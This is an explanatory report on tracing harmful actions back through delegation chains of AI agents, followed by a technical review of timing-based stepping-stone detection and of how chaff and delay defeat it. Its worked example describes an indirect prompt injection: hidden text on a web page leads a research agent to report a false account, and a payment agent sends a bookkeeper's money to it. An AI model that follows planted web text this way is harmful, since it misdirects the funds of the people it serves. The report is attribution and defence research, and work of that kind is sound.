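# Tracing harmful actions back through chains of AI agents: what timing, traffic and records can show

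## What has to be traced in a chain of agents, and how tracing through relay hosts began

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions and carry them out through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a bank's payment interface. A person gives a task to one agent, which may pass parts of it to other agents, which may do the same again. The resulting sequence is a delegation chain. Attribution is the problem of tracing harm at the far end of such a chain back to whatever produced it.

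An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its operator deploys it and holds the account it uses to call a model. The vendor hosts the model and logs the calls made from that account. One company can fill more than one of these roles.

Network security has an older version of this problem, in which intruders hide their origin by relaying connections through other people's computers. Since the 1990s, researchers have built automatic methods to trace these connections back to their source. The early methods compared the contents of the connections, while later ones compared only the timing of packets.

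### A payment to the wrong account

Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm asks an AI assistant to pay a supplier. The assistant, which the firm rents from a software company, sends a research agent to look up the supplier's bank details and tells a payment agent to transfer the money once the details arrive. The research agent opens a web page where a stranger has planted an instruction, invisible to human readers, to report a different account number. The research agent reports that number, and the payment agent sends the money to that account.

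The user's request was legitimate, but the stranger's text steered the agent. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines it as text from an outside source steering an agent that the source has no right to give orders to.

Such instructions exist on the live web. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two internet-scanning services, and confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages. About 70% were in parts of the page that browsers never display. Few of the instructions look like attempts at theft. The most common template tells the model to return random numbers, and many site owners plant such text to confuse or detect automated visitors. When the researchers had 13 models summarise affected pages, compliance was highest,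 at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure.

Attackers do better when they adapt to their target. In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran four automated attack services against ten working agent applications, including a banking assistant made of several agents. The services achieved verified violations of security policy at rates between 21.0% and 25.4%. Verification also matters for attribution, because an agent's statement that it has leaked a file or made a payment does not establish that it did. Zhou and colleagues therefore checked execution records and the state of the application instead.

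Payments can also involve several agents. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes a version of Google's Agent Payments Protocol in which a purchase passes among a shopping agent, a merchant agent, a payment processor agent and an agent that holds the user's credentials. Planted text can lead such a system to make a transaction that is formally valid but not what the user wanted, and the bank's record of the payment would then look ordinary.

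### Which agent, which words, which principal

Three questions about the misdirected payment are easy to confuse: which agent acted or erred, which prompt or piece of content caused it to do so, and which principal is responsible for the result.

The payment agent moved the money, but it did what it had been asked to do. The error arose when the research agent treated a line on a web page as an instruction. Finding the responsible agent and step from a log is called failure attribution. Someone outside the delegation chain wrote the line, and to trace it back to them an investigator needs provenance, a record of where an instruction, a piece of data or an authorisation came from and what was done with it. Those who might be held accountable include the firm, the software company, the model vendor and the person who wrote the line.

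Identifying an agent's operator may not identify anyone who intended harm. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, define agent attribution as determining the operator who deployed the agent behind an observed interaction. Here that is the software company, which meant no harm. Identifying it would still be useful, because the company can stop the agent and preserve its logs. Chocron and colleagues count an agent that a web page has redirected as a case of unintentional harm, but they add that this label describes only the operator's intent. It leaves open whether the operator bears responsibility.

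Causing harm and being responsible for it therefore need separate treatment. A common test of causation is to ask whether the harm would still have happened without a given event. The money would not have gone astray without the research agent's report, the transfer, the assistant's delegation or the bookkeeper's request. Everyone in the chain therefore counts as a cause, so the test alone cannot determine who is responsible.

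Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, take up this difficulty for groups of agents and machines that work under the direction of language models. They first discard any command whose effect never reached the outcome. For the rest they look for a smallest set *X* of messages whose change would have prevented the harm while a set *W* of other messages stays as it was. Each message in *X* then receives the grade

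1 / (|*X*| + |*W*|)

where the bars denote the number of messages in a set. If the research agent's report was the only source of the false number, changing that one message prevents the loss, and its grade is 1. If two research agents had independently reported the same false number, and either report would have sufficed, an investigator would have to change both, and each would get ½. The grades are not shares of blame and need not add up to one.

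Du and Chen keep this measure of causal involvement separate from culpability. They judge culpability by four questions borrowed from negligence law: what duty a participant had, whether it breached that duty, whether the breach made a difference, and how much damage resulted. Suppose the payment agent had a duty to check new account numbers against the firm's records and skipped the check. The breach made a difference if the records held the right number, but not if they were empty. An agent that faithfully passed on what it received is also labelled a "conduit", to distinguish it from an agent that originated a bad instruction. The scheme also covers omissions, such as a supervisor's failure to halt the payment.

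All this assumes that somebody has written the duties down, but often nobody has. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) traces a chain from developer through operator, user, agent and tools to the final action, and finds no link that is obviously responsible. It warns that attackers can design an attack to spread responsibility as thinly as possible. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies, reports that responsibility also becomes diffuse when agents trigger one another's behaviour. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) cites one precedent in company law, which can hold a firm liable as a single body instead of dividing the blame among employees.

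### What each observer can see

No single party sees the whole chain. Chocron and colleagues describe a gap between those who encounter the agent in the world and the vendor that runs its model. The table below adds the viewpoints of the operator and of someone who records traffic on a network link.

| Observer | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | The harmful act and its local traces: payments, messages, source accounts, traffic at the victim's own end | The vendor, the model session and the account behind the agent |
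| Network monitor | Which hosts exchange packets, when, how many and of what size | The contents of encrypted packets, and what a host does between receiving and sending |
| Model vendor | Each model call: input, output, time, session and account | The agent's tools, its actions in the world, and any rewriting of text before the call |
| Operator | The agent's instructions, tools and running code, and whatever logs the operator keeps | Who wrote the outside content, and what happened inside agents that others operate |

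In the payment case, the firm is better placed than most victims because it knows which assistant it rented. The supplier knows only that no money has arrived. The vendor probably has the exact text of the planted instruction, because the research agent had to send the page's text to the model, but it has no reason to single out that call. If the payment agent runs on another vendor's model, that vendor holds some of the evidence too.

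One way to bridge the gap is for an investigator to place distinctive content, called a canary, where an agent will read it. The vendor can then search its logs for that content. Chocron and colleagues propose this because manual investigation works for single incidents but is too slow for many. Manual investigation combines platform records, infrastructure logs, financial trails and legal process.

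The operator's view looks the most complete, but it is also the easiest to dispute. Du and Chen point out that existing agent logs were built for debugging, so an investigator cannot use them to prove who wrote the entries, in what order, or that none have been removed. The operator may also be under suspicion. Even if investigators pool every view and see all the agents' communication, the agents can coordinate in ways that investigators cannot distinguish from harmless exchange, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025).

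The network monitor needs the least cooperation of the four observers. It needs none from the vendor, the operator or the agent, and it can work when the packets' contents are encrypted. Researchers on relay hosts have studied for decades what a monitor can infer from packets alone.

### Stepping stones

Suppose an attacker at computer A logs in to computer B and from there attacks computer C. The victim at C sees only traffic from B. Wang, Reeves and Wu (2002) use this example to set out the problem in *Inter-Packet Delay Based Correlation for Tracing Encrypted Connections Through Stepping Stones*. B is a stepping stone, a host through which an attacker relays a connection to hide its origin. A longer chain has several stepping stones, and the victim still sees only the last connection.

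Before there were automatic methods, tracing relied on telephone calls and took a long time. Stoll's *Stalking the Wily Hacker* describes how the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory discovered an intruder in August 1986, let him continue, and printed out what he did. Tracing him to his source took nearly a year and the help of many organisations. Yoda and Etoh's *Finding a Connection Chain for Tracing Intruders* (2000) explains that such work was slow because a relay host's log leads back only one link. The next host may be in another country, with an administrator who pays it little attention, and intruders usually erase the logs.

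The first automatic systems were meant to improve the records that hosts kept. In the Caller Identification System of 1993, a computer that received a login requested from the previous host a list of the hosts before it. The computer then queried each host on the list and accepted the login only if the responses agreed. An intruder who controls a host also controls its responses, so, as Wang and colleagues observe, a single compromised host can mislead the whole system.

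Researchers therefore looked for evidence in network traffic instead of on the hosts. Internet traffic travels in packets. Each packet has a header, which holds addresses and other delivery information, and a payload, which holds the contents. A flow is the series of packets in one connection, with their times, sizes and directions. Flow correlation uses timing, size and volume to decide whether two flows belong to the same chain. It relies on the assumption that some property of the traffic survives each relay.

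### From contents to timing

The most obvious such property is the text itself. If the intruder types a command at A, the same characters pass from A to B and from B to C. In 1995, Staniford-Chen and Heberlein used this to build "thumbprints", small summaries of how often each character occurred in a connection during a given period. Monitors at different points could store the summaries and compare them after an attack. Wang (2006), in *The loop fallacy and deterministic serialisation in tracing intrusion connections*, notes that the method worked even if the attacker controlled every stepping stone, and was useful even if only some of the internet participated.

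Encryption ended the matching of traffic by its text. When a relay receives encrypted traffic and re-encrypts it for the next host, the two payloads have no visible text in common, but an observer can still see when the packets move.

Zhang and Paxson, in *Detecting Stepping Stones* (2000), compared when connections resume after a pause. People typing at a terminal pause often, and about a quarter of keystroke packets follow the previous one by half a second or more. Zhang and Paxson called a flow idle when it had carried no new data for half a second. When the user types again, the flows into and out of the relay resume within a short interval of each other. The method counts how many idle periods end almost together and divides by the number of idle periods in whichever connection has fewer. A ratio of 0.3 or more marked a candidate pair. To remove pairs that had matched by chance, further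 rules required that the same flow consistently resume first and that several coincidences occur in a row.

In the same year, Yoda and Etoh compared connections by their time lags. Every connection of the type they studied numbers its bytes, so an investigator can draw a curve of bytes sent against time. They slid one connection's curve over the other's until the two were as close as possible without crossing, and called the average remaining gap in time the deviation. They proved that, for two flows in the same direction on the same chain, the deviation cannot exceed the average delay between the two points minus the smallest delay. If three bytes take 100, 120 and 140 milliseconds to travel between the monitors, the average is 120 and the limit is 20. The deviation stays the same if a slow satellite link adds half a second to every byte's delay, or if a monitor's clock is a minute fast.

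Wang and colleagues compared the gaps between successive packets. One of their four measures takes a run of gaps from each flow, pairs them in order, and divides the sum of the smaller gaps in each pair by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose one flow has gaps of 200, 900 and 300 milliseconds and another has 210, 880 and 310. The ratio is 1,380 to 1,420, or 0.97. The first flow scores 0.34 against an unrelated flow with gaps of 600, 150 and 400 milliseconds. An investigator can apply the method while a connection is still open because it works on a moving window of packets.

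According to Wang and colleagues, matching the ends of idle periods needs precisely synchronised clocks, which makes it awkward to use across distant monitors. Zhang and Paxson avoided this problem by watching a single link at the edge of a site, where one clock is enough. The deviation method needs no common clock, but it depends on a one-to-one match between bytes, and some forms of encryption add bytes. Comparing the gaps between packets avoids both problems. All three methods, however, were designed to trace a person at a keyboard. Yoda and Etoh state that they assume an intruder who types commands by hand rather than running a script.

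### Disturbed traffic and false alarms

Jitter is variation in packet delay, whether natural or added on purpose. Chaff is dummy packets inserted into a flow so that the two sides of a relay no longer match packet for packet. Padding is extra bytes added to packets so that their sizes reveal less.

The literature does not consistently distinguish padding from chaff. *Robust Network-Based Attack Attribution through Probabilistic Watermarking of Packet Flows* uses "packet padding" for bogus packets, which this report calls chaff, and *Tracing the Chain* (Mathews, Wright and Hopper, 2026) describes chaff as "fake or padding packets". The distinction matters because extra bytes distort the deviation but leave the gaps between packets unchanged, whereas an extra packet splits one gap into two.

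Defenders can also disturb traffic by adding a pattern of small delays to a flow so that they can recognise it further along. This pattern is called a flow watermark. Researchers have proved some limits on how much jitter or chaff a tracer can tolerate, with or without a watermark.

Two rates describe how well a method performs. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real matches it finds. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-matches it wrongly reports as matches. Studies differ in what they count. Wang and colleagues define the TPR over packets within flows, while Mathews and colleagues consider pairs of flows.

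A detector with a low false positive rate can still be unusable. Mathews and colleagues imagine a gateway with a million pairs of connections an hour, of which ten belong to a real relay chain. A detector that finds all ten and has a false positive rate of 1% also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand is genuine. Even at a rate of one in 100,000, it would raise about ten false alarms an hour, as many as there are real pairs. An investigator who starts from a known attack and a narrow time window compares far fewer pairs, so a detector that is useless for routine monitoring can still be quite helpful after an incident.

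### Linked hosts and unnamed people

Wang and colleagues define the tracing problem as finding all the other connections in a chain, given the last one. Those connections identify the hosts, but even correctly matched connections don't identify the people using them. A network address only marks where packets can be sent, providers reassign addresses, and several people may use one machine. If the trail reaches the attacker's own computer, someone still has to establish who was using it.

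The use of a relay host, or stepping stone, is not proof of wrongdoing. Zhang and Paxson found more than 100 stepping stones a day at the University of California at Berkeley, and virtually all were legitimate, though they had expected most to belong to intruders. Some users went through a campus machine because a distant computer trusted it. One user regularly logged in from Berkeley to a site in Asia and from there back to Berkeley, for no reason the researchers could discover.

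Wang showed in 2006 that even a tracer who identifies every connection in a chain may not know their order, because a chain can pass through the same host twice. A tracer with the complete set can restore the order by pairing each connection with its neighbour. One who watches only part of the network may recover only fragments of the chain, some of which cannot be put in order.

In the case of the misdirected payment, a perfect match would link the computers that run the assistant and its two helpers, but it would not single out the web page as the source of the false number or identify the stranger. Such a match may also be unavailable. A stepping stone passes on the same keystrokes it receives, whereas the research agent receives a request, fetches pages, calls a model several times and writes a new message.

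Zhang and Paxson had already distinguished such hosts from relays. Their example was machines in some denial-of-service attacks, where incoming traffic triggers outgoing traffic that is not a copy of it. They wrote that this produces different patterns of coincidence from the ones their algorithm looks for. They left the case to future work, but suggested that a monitor might notice a long-idle host becoming active just after it accepts a connection. An agent that receives a delegated task is more like that kind of host than like a relay, except that a busy agent may seldom be idle.

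## What has been proved about matching traffic by timing

Intruders who control a relay can defeat the early timing methods by delaying some packets more than others. They cannot delay packets indefinitely, because they have to read the reply to one command before choosing the next. Since 2002, researchers have used this constraint to prove what a tracer can still infer from timing, and how much chaff (dummy packets) it takes to prevent that. The proofs all concern hosts that relay packets, and several of the guarantees probably fail for agents, which do more than relay.

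### Jitter with a maximum delay

*Multiscale Stepping-Stone Detection* (Donoho and colleagues, 2002) assumes that an intruder can delay a packet only up to some limit, beyond which the connection becomes too slow to use. Under this assumption, two flows on the same chain still resemble each other over longer periods, however the intruder varies the delays.

Suppose a relay forwards every packet within one second, and a monitor counts the packets entering and leaving it during the same ten minutes. The two counts can differ only because of packets that were inside the relay when the ten minutes began or ended. Over an hour, the counts are about six times as large, but the possible difference between them is no larger.

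Donoho and colleagues used wavelets to compare flows at many time scales. For the simplest wavelet, the Haar wavelet, the coefficient of a time window is the number of packets in its first half minus the number in its second half. Repeating the calculation with windows of different lengths separates fast changes from slow ones. A two-second window responds to the gaps between keystrokes, while a twenty-minute window responds to the difference between a busy ten minutes and a quiet ten minutes.

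Let *B* be the number of packets waiting inside the relay at a given moment. For the same window, the coefficients *D* of the incoming and outgoing flows satisfy

*D*(out) = *D*(in) + *B*(start) − 2*B*(middle) + *B*(end)

If the relay never holds more than *p* packets, the two coefficients differ by at most 2*p*, however long the window is. The coefficients tend to grow as the window gets longer. When packets arrive at random, averaging one a second, a coefficient is typically about 4 for a 16-second window and about 40 for a 1,600-second window. If *p* is 4, jitter can change a coefficient by at most 8, which is enough to spoil the comparison over 16 seconds but not over 1,600. A tracer can therefore ignore the short windows and compare the long ones.

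The argument shows that a resemblance remains, but not how often unrelated flows also resemble each other. Two people in the same office, for example, may both type all morning and stop for lunch. Kuo and Huang (2008), in *An Algorithm to Detect Stepping-Stones in the Presence of Chaff Packets*, list the false positive rate among the issues that Donoho and colleagues did not consider.

### Counting packets in and out

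In 2004, Blum, Song and Venkataraman developed a test with a guaranteed false positive rate. They added the assumption that the intruder sends at most *p* packets within the maximum delay. *Detecting Encrypted Interactive Stepping-Stone Connections*, by He and Tong, describes the test and improves on it.

A monitor goes through the packets of both flows in time order, adding one to a running total for each incoming packet and subtracting one for each outgoing packet. On a real chain, this total stays within *p* of its starting value. The relay can hold a packet for no longer than the maximum delay, and at most *p* packets can arrive in that time, so it never holds more than *p* at once. The total can also fall below zero, because the relay may already be holding up to *p* packets when the monitor starts.

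The following invented example uses *p* = 2.

| Packet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relayed pair | in | out | in | in | out | out | in | out | in |
| Difference | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unrelated pair | in | out | out | in | in | in | out | in | in |
| Difference | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The relayed pair stays within the limit of 2. The unrelated pair exceeds the limit at the ninth packet, so the test rejects it.

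An unrelated pair can stay within the limit for a while by luck, so the test needs enough packets to make this unlikely. Blum and colleagues divide the packets into groups of 2(*p* + 1)² and restart the difference from zero in each group. They report a match only if the difference stays within *p* in every group. To keep the probability of a false match at or below δ, the test needs

2(*p* + 1)² log₂(1/δ)

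packets, counting both flows together.

The formula follows from the behaviour of a random walk. The proof models unrelated flows as independent Poisson processes, in which packets arrive at random, independently of one another, at a constant average rate. If the two flows are equally fast, the next packet is as likely to come from one as from the other, so the difference between their packet counts is equally likely to rise or fall by one. The difference takes an average of (*p* + 1)² packets to exceed *p*. After twice that many packets, the probability that it has not yet exceeded *p* is at most one half, so each further group of 2(*p* + 1)² packets at least halves the probability of a false match. If one flow is faster than the other, the difference drifts and passes the limit sooner.

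With *p* at 4, a group has 50 packets, and ten groups, or 500 packets, bring the probability of a false match below one in a thousand. With *p* at 20, the same confidence takes 8,820 packets. The test therefore needs many more packets when the intruder can tolerate long delays or sends packets quickly. Raising the confidence adds far fewer. With *p* at 4, going from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of packets, to 1,000.

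In principle, this would solve the problem of false alarms at a busy gateway. If a monitor compares a million pairs of connections, and each pair has a one-in-a-billion chance of a false match, there should be about one false match in every thousand such searches. Achieving that probability with *p* at 4 takes 1,500 packets from each pair.

He and Tong's improvement uses the fact that, on a real chain, the gap between the highest and lowest values of the difference cannot exceed *p* either. In the table, the unrelated pair has already been down to −1 when it reaches 2 at the sixth packet. The gap is 3, so their version rejects the pair three packets earlier. Their upper bound on the probability of a false match after *n* packets is

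(*p* + 1)ρⁿ / (1 − ρ), where ρ = cos(π / (*p* + 2))

When *p* is 4, this bound falls below one in a thousand after 74 packets, whereas Blum and colleagues' formula requires 500. The number of packets needed still grows slightly faster than the square of *p*. A monitor can run the test on many pairs at once, because for each pair it needs to store only the current difference, its highest and lowest values, and the number of packets so far.

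As long as the assumptions hold, neither version ever misses a real chain. The false positive guarantee is less robust because it depends on the Poisson model of unrelated traffic. *The Embedding Capacity of Information Flows Under Renewal Traffic* (Marano, Matta and colleagues, 2011) notes that this model rarely fits real traffic. The calculation also does not cover two flows that rise and fall together for some outside reason, because they are not independent. He and Tong recommend their test for ruling out most pairs and leaving a much smaller number for closer examination, which is a more modest use than proving that two connections belong together.

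### Packets without a partner

Both versions of the count test assume that every packet entering the relay leaves it exactly once. Ordinary network faults alone can break this assumption. If a packet is lost on the way out of a relay, or its acknowledgement is lost on the way back, the sender resends the packet, and a monitor may count two packets on one side and one on the other.

Kuo and Huang show that a single corrupted packet can defeat a related method, which pairs each incoming packet with an outgoing one and reports a match only if every pair falls within the maximum delay. They captured 80 packets from each of several connections. On the real chain, the first 71 packets each left the relay within a tenth of a second of arriving, but the 72nd was corrupted and had an apparent delay of about 14 seconds. A limit of a tenth of a second would therefore have rejected the real chain, and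 raising it to 14 seconds would have accepted an unrelated connection. Kuo and Huang instead counted the share of packets that had no partner within a tenth of a second, which was 1% for the real chain and 98% and 99% for the two unrelated connections.

An intruder can cause the same effect deliberately by adding chaff, which is dummy packets that appear on only one side of a relay. Each one permanently shifts the count difference by one, so a real chain can eventually look unrelated. Blum and colleagues adapted their test to allow for some chaff and gave bounds on how much an intruder would have to send to evade it. Wu and Huang (2007) say in *Detecting Stepping-Stone with Chaff Perturbations* that earlier work had to assume a cap on the total number of chaff packets. That is a strong assumption for a long connection, because an intruder who adds chaff at a steady rate will eventually exceed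 any cap.

In *Detecting encrypted stepping-stone connections*, He and Tong (2007) removed the cap on chaff. They proved that their tests can tolerate chaff in proportion to the intruder's own traffic, and that the false-positive rate still approaches zero as more packets are observed if normal traffic is Poisson. They also showed that a tracer can assume a limit on how many packets the relay can hold instead of a limit on delay.

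However, no test works once chaff exceeds a certain share of the traffic, and He and Tong (2008) found the exact threshold in *Detection of information flows*. Below it, a detector exists whose rates of false positives and missed chains both approach zero as the number of packets grows. Above it, an intruder can make the two sides of a relay indistinguishable from independent traffic, so a longer recording doesn't help.

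For Poisson traffic the threshold has a simple form. Let λ be the average number of packets a second in each flow and Δ the maximum delay in seconds, so that λΔ is the average number of packets that arrive within the maximum delay. Marano and colleagues give the largest share of packets that a hidden flow can account for as

λΔ / (1 + λΔ)

The rest must be chaff, so the threshold is 1 / (1 + λΔ). At one packet a second, 80% of the packets would have to be chaff if the maximum delay were a quarter of a second, but only 20% if it were four seconds. Longer delays help the intruder because a packet's departure time then depends less closely on its arrival time.

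Marano and colleagues extended the result to traffic with other patterns of gaps between packets. When λΔ is large, the required share of chaff is approximately γ / (λΔ), where γ is the variance of the gaps divided by the square of their average. For Poisson traffic, γ is 1. Burstier traffic has a higher γ, so hiding a flow in it takes more chaff. Their predictions closely matched recorded network traffic for short maximum delays, but not for the longer ones that matter most to an intruder. They traced the discrepancy to their model, which treats each gap as independent of the others.

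Adding relays makes it harder to hide from a tracer who can observe the whole path, though this is of little use to a victim who sees only the last connection. He and Tong (2007) proved in *Detecting information flows* that the share of chaff a detector can tolerate approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of hops increases. The intruder has to make the traffic at each hop look independent of the traffic at the others while still delivering the real packets on time, and fewer real packets can meet both conditions on a longer path.

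All these limits apply to a tracer who only watches traffic, and one who adds a flow watermark has more information to use. The limits describe what is possible in principle, whereas laboratory tests measure how much accuracy particular methods lose to jitter and chaff.

### Where agents depart from the assumptions

None of these theorems is about agents, so any conclusion about a delegation chain is an inference from their assumptions. The main assumptions are that a relay passes packets on one for one and within a maximum delay, that the connection lasts long enough to supply the required packets, and that the traffic follows a single path.

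Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, describe several ways agents run by different operators can share a task. In the hop-by-hop design, an agent decides which part of a task it can do, does that part, and writes a new task for the next agent from what remains. It sends this on with the user's original request and all the work completed so far. An agent comes closest to acting as a relay when it decides that another agent is better suited and does none of the work itself.

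A message in this design usually changes length at each step and tends to grow as completed work accumulates, and longer messages need more packets. The number of packets an agent receives therefore sets no fixed limit on the number it sends, so the difference between the two counts can exceed any *p* even when the delegation is real.

Other designs depart further from one-for-one relaying. Agents may divide a task by negotiation or bidding, work on the parts in parallel and then combine the results, so one flow splits into several that later merge. In a "blackboard" design, agents post tasks to a shared memory, and any qualified agent can claim them. The agent that posts a task and the agent that claims it may never exchange a packet directly.

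When an agent uses a tool, the request it sends and the reply it receives can be very different in size. In *Stepping-Stone Detection via Request-Response Traffic Analysis*, Huang, Lychev and Yang (2006) studied requests and replies on ordinary login chains. They recorded people typing text and searching for files through a stepping stone in Houston, and found no fixed limit on the difference between the number of packets sent and the number returned. The bound in the count test applies only to relayed traffic that travels in the same direction, so in the case of the misdirected payment, it would not apply to the research agent's request for a web page and the page that comes back.

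Delay makes matching harder even when an agent copies its input perfectly. In the hop-by-hop design, an agent does its share of the work before sending the rest on, which can involve several model calls and long waits for tools. Suppose this took up to five minutes and the agent handled at most two packets a second in each direction. Then *p* would be 600, and Blum and colleagues' formula would require about 7.2 million packets for a false match probability of one in a thousand. Collecting them would take about three weeks at full speed. Chaff would also be far more effective, because the Poisson threshold is about 0.3% at an average of one packet a second and a maximum delay of five minutes.

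Few delegations would last nearly that long. A person logged in through a relay may type for hours, whereas an agent in the hop-by-hop design hands over its work in a single message. An internet packet commonly carries up to about 1,400 bytes, so a message of 7,000 characters would fill about five packets. The sender would normally transmit them in quick succession, and the gaps between them would depend more on the condition of the network than on anything the agent did. Even He and Tong's less demanding test would need many times as many packets.

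The path also varies. According to Laws and colleagues, some hop-by-hop systems follow a fixed sequence of agents, while others, such as AgentNet and PANDA, choose the next agent as they go. They point out that existing methods for finding malicious nodes in a network send probes along a known path, but in these systems nobody knows the path or the participants in advance. A tracer would have the same difficulty deciding where to put monitors, and He and Tong's result about longer chains helps only if the monitors are in the right places. The last agent also sends the result of the task straight to the user, whereas replies on a login chain come back through every relay.

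The count test and the tests that tolerate a proportion of chaff would therefore lose their guarantees of never missing a real chain. The proof that flows resemble each other over long periods would no longer apply either, because the incoming and outgoing counts would no longer differ only by what was waiting inside the host. A busy agent may still keep its helpers busy, and a monitor might notice. But the theorem would not guarantee any minimum resemblance between their traffic, and several unrelated agents might be just as busy at the same time.

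The false positive guarantee depends on how unrelated flows behave and assumes nothing about what happens inside a host. False matches would be as rare as the formula predicts if unrelated agents produced independent Poisson traffic, but they probably do not. An agent that sends whole messages produces bursts of packets, and two unrelated agents may both start work on the hour or react to the same news.

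He and Tong's negative result carries over to agents more easily. An agent's software can delay packets and add dummy ones just as a relay can, so if a relay can hide a flow from every possible timing test, an agent that behaved the same way could too.

The original theorems still apply wherever an agent's traffic passes through an ordinary relay. If an operator sends an agent's connections through a server that forwards packets one for one within a known delay, the traffic on the two sides must stay within the same limits whether a person or a program produced it. But a tracer would have to reconsider the speed limit. He and Tong justify it by the time an intruder needs to process one command's response before sending the next, and software can do that much faster than a person. A higher speed means a larger *p*, and the number of packets the tracer needs rises roughly with the square of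 *p*.

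## Laboratory tests of tracing through relay hosts

The proofs about bounded delay do not establish how accurate a working program is, which only tests can show. Researchers in Britain tested eight methods in 2020, and a group in the United States tested a newer one, ESPRESSO, in 2026. Both groups generated their own attack traffic because they could find no suitable public recordings. Neither group's tests involved AI agents.

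### Eight methods on the same traffic

For two decades most researchers had tested their detectors on private data, so nobody could compare the results. Clausen, Gibson and Aspinall (2020), in *Evading stepping-stone detection with enough chaff*, rebuilt eight methods and ran them all on the same traffic.

The researchers simulated an attacker's computer, four relay hosts and a target, linked by SSH, an encrypted protocol for logging in to remote machines. A script sent common commands in random order, with pauses modelled on the time people take to think and type. Delay, bandwidth and packet loss varied from run to run. They recorded 30,000 pairs of connections without any evasion, 30,000 with added delays and 30,000 with chaff. To measure false positives, they used another 100,000 pairs of ordinary connections: 60,000 from a commercial internet backbone, 20,000 SSH sessions that passed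 through no relay, and 20,000 video streams.

The eight methods use different kinds of evidence. PContext compares the gaps between packets, as the early timing methods did. DeepCorr uses a neural network to predict whether two flows match from their packet gaps and sizes. WuNeur, RWalk and C-Over measure how long replies take to come back, which is longer for long chains. Ano1 and Ano2 look for signs that someone has delayed packets or added chaff, rather than matching flows. WM is a flow watermark.

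The table gives each method's AUC, which is the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen real match higher than a randomly chosen non-match. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method would give 1. Each of the last two columns shows results at one high level of disturbance.

| Method | Evidence | No evasion | Delay | Chaff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PContext | Gaps between packets | 0.998 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
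| DeepCorr | Gaps and packet sizes | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.886 |
| WuNeur | Reply times | 0.938 | 0.613 | 0.615 |
| RWalk | Reply times and packet counts | 0.853 | 0.641 | 0.641 |
| C-Over | Reply times | 0.965 | 0.952 | 0.589 |
| Ano1 | Signs of evasion | not tested | 0.997 | 0.782 |
| Ano2 | Signs of evasion | not tested | 0.996 | 0.738 |
| WM | Watermark | 0.9998 | 0.562 | 0.839 |

When no evasion was used, most of the methods performed roughly as their designers had claimed. The watermark did best, and PContext and DeepCorr each found about 80% of the real matches at a false positive rate (FPR) below 0.1%.

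With delays added, PContext and the watermark were little better than guessing. The watermark withstood delays only about a third as long as its designers had claimed, though Clausen and colleagues say a slightly different setting in their version may explain this. The delays hardly affected DeepCorr, and the two methods that look for evasion detected them fairly reliably. C-Over also did well, but only when it monitored the last connection in the chain. It did as badly as the other methods based on reply times when it monitored the connection before that.

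Chaff harmed every method, and once it made up most of the packets, none of the eight could reliably detect a stepping stone. This contradicted claims that PContext, RWalk, Ano1 and Ano2 were robust to chaff, although those claims rested on tests with less of it. Clausen and colleagues add that some of the earlier tests used very simple chaff or inserted it into recordings afterwards.

DeepCorr's AUC of 0.886 with chaff may overstate how useful it is, because AUC gives equal weight to all false positive rates (FPRs), including ones far too high for practical use. Clausen and colleagues also measured how many matches each method found at an FPR of 0.4%. Even at that rate, a gateway that compares a million pairs of connections an hour would raise 4,000 false alarms an hour.

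About half the false alarms from PContext and DeepCorr, the most accurate methods that only watch traffic, came from ordinary SSH sessions, after adjusting for the amount of each kind of traffic. These methods were most prone to false alarms when legitimate users did much the same things as the simulated attacker.

DeepCorr was the only method that matched flows well despite delay, and it lost the least accuracy to chaff among the methods that rely only on observing traffic. Clausen and colleagues concluded that neural networks had the most potential against evasion if researchers trained them on suitable data.

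### How ESPRESSO compares two flows

Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr (2018) designed the method in *DeepCorr* mainly for Tor, an anonymity network that usually relays each connection through three computers so that none of them can identify both the user and the destination. Someone who records traffic entering and leaving Tor can try to match the two, which is much the same problem as matching flows through a stepping stone.

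DeepCorr has to run its neural network once for every pair of flows, so 10,000 flows on each side require 100 million runs. In *DeepCoFFEA*, Oh, Yang and colleagues (2022) found that this took five and a half days on one graphics processor. Their own method, also called DeepCoFFEA, uses a network to convert each flow separately into short lists of numbers called embeddings. The network learns to give matching flows similar embeddings, so comparing a pair takes only simple arithmetic.

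DeepCoFFEA also divides each flow into 11 overlapping stretches of time, compares two flows stretch by stretch, and counts them as a match only if nearly all the stretches agree. Suppose that a stretch agrees 95% of the time in a real match and 10% in a non-match, and that at least nine of the 11 must agree. If the stretches were independent, the method would find 98% of real matches and wrongly accept about one non-match in 22 million. The stretches are only partly independent, so the actual gain is smaller.

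ESPRESSO builds on this approach. It was also first developed for Tor, and Mathews and colleagues adapted it to stepping stones. Its first change is in how it represents a flow. A relay often repackages data, so one packet of 1,000 bytes may leave as two of 500. Every later packet then has a different position in the sequence on each side of the relay, and a method that matches packets by position compares the wrong ones.

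ESPRESSO therefore groups packets by time, dividing 36 seconds of traffic into 1,200 intervals of 30 milliseconds. For each interval it records the number of packets and bytes in each direction, their sums and differences, and a running total of bytes. The fiftieth interval then covers the same moment in both flows, however many packets it contains. In the example above, the extra packet changes the count in only one interval.

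A transformer, a type of neural network, processes the whole sequence and produces a series of embeddings, each covering about four and a half seconds. An embedding can therefore reflect what happened earlier or later in the flow, whereas DeepCoFFEA's network processes each stretch separately.

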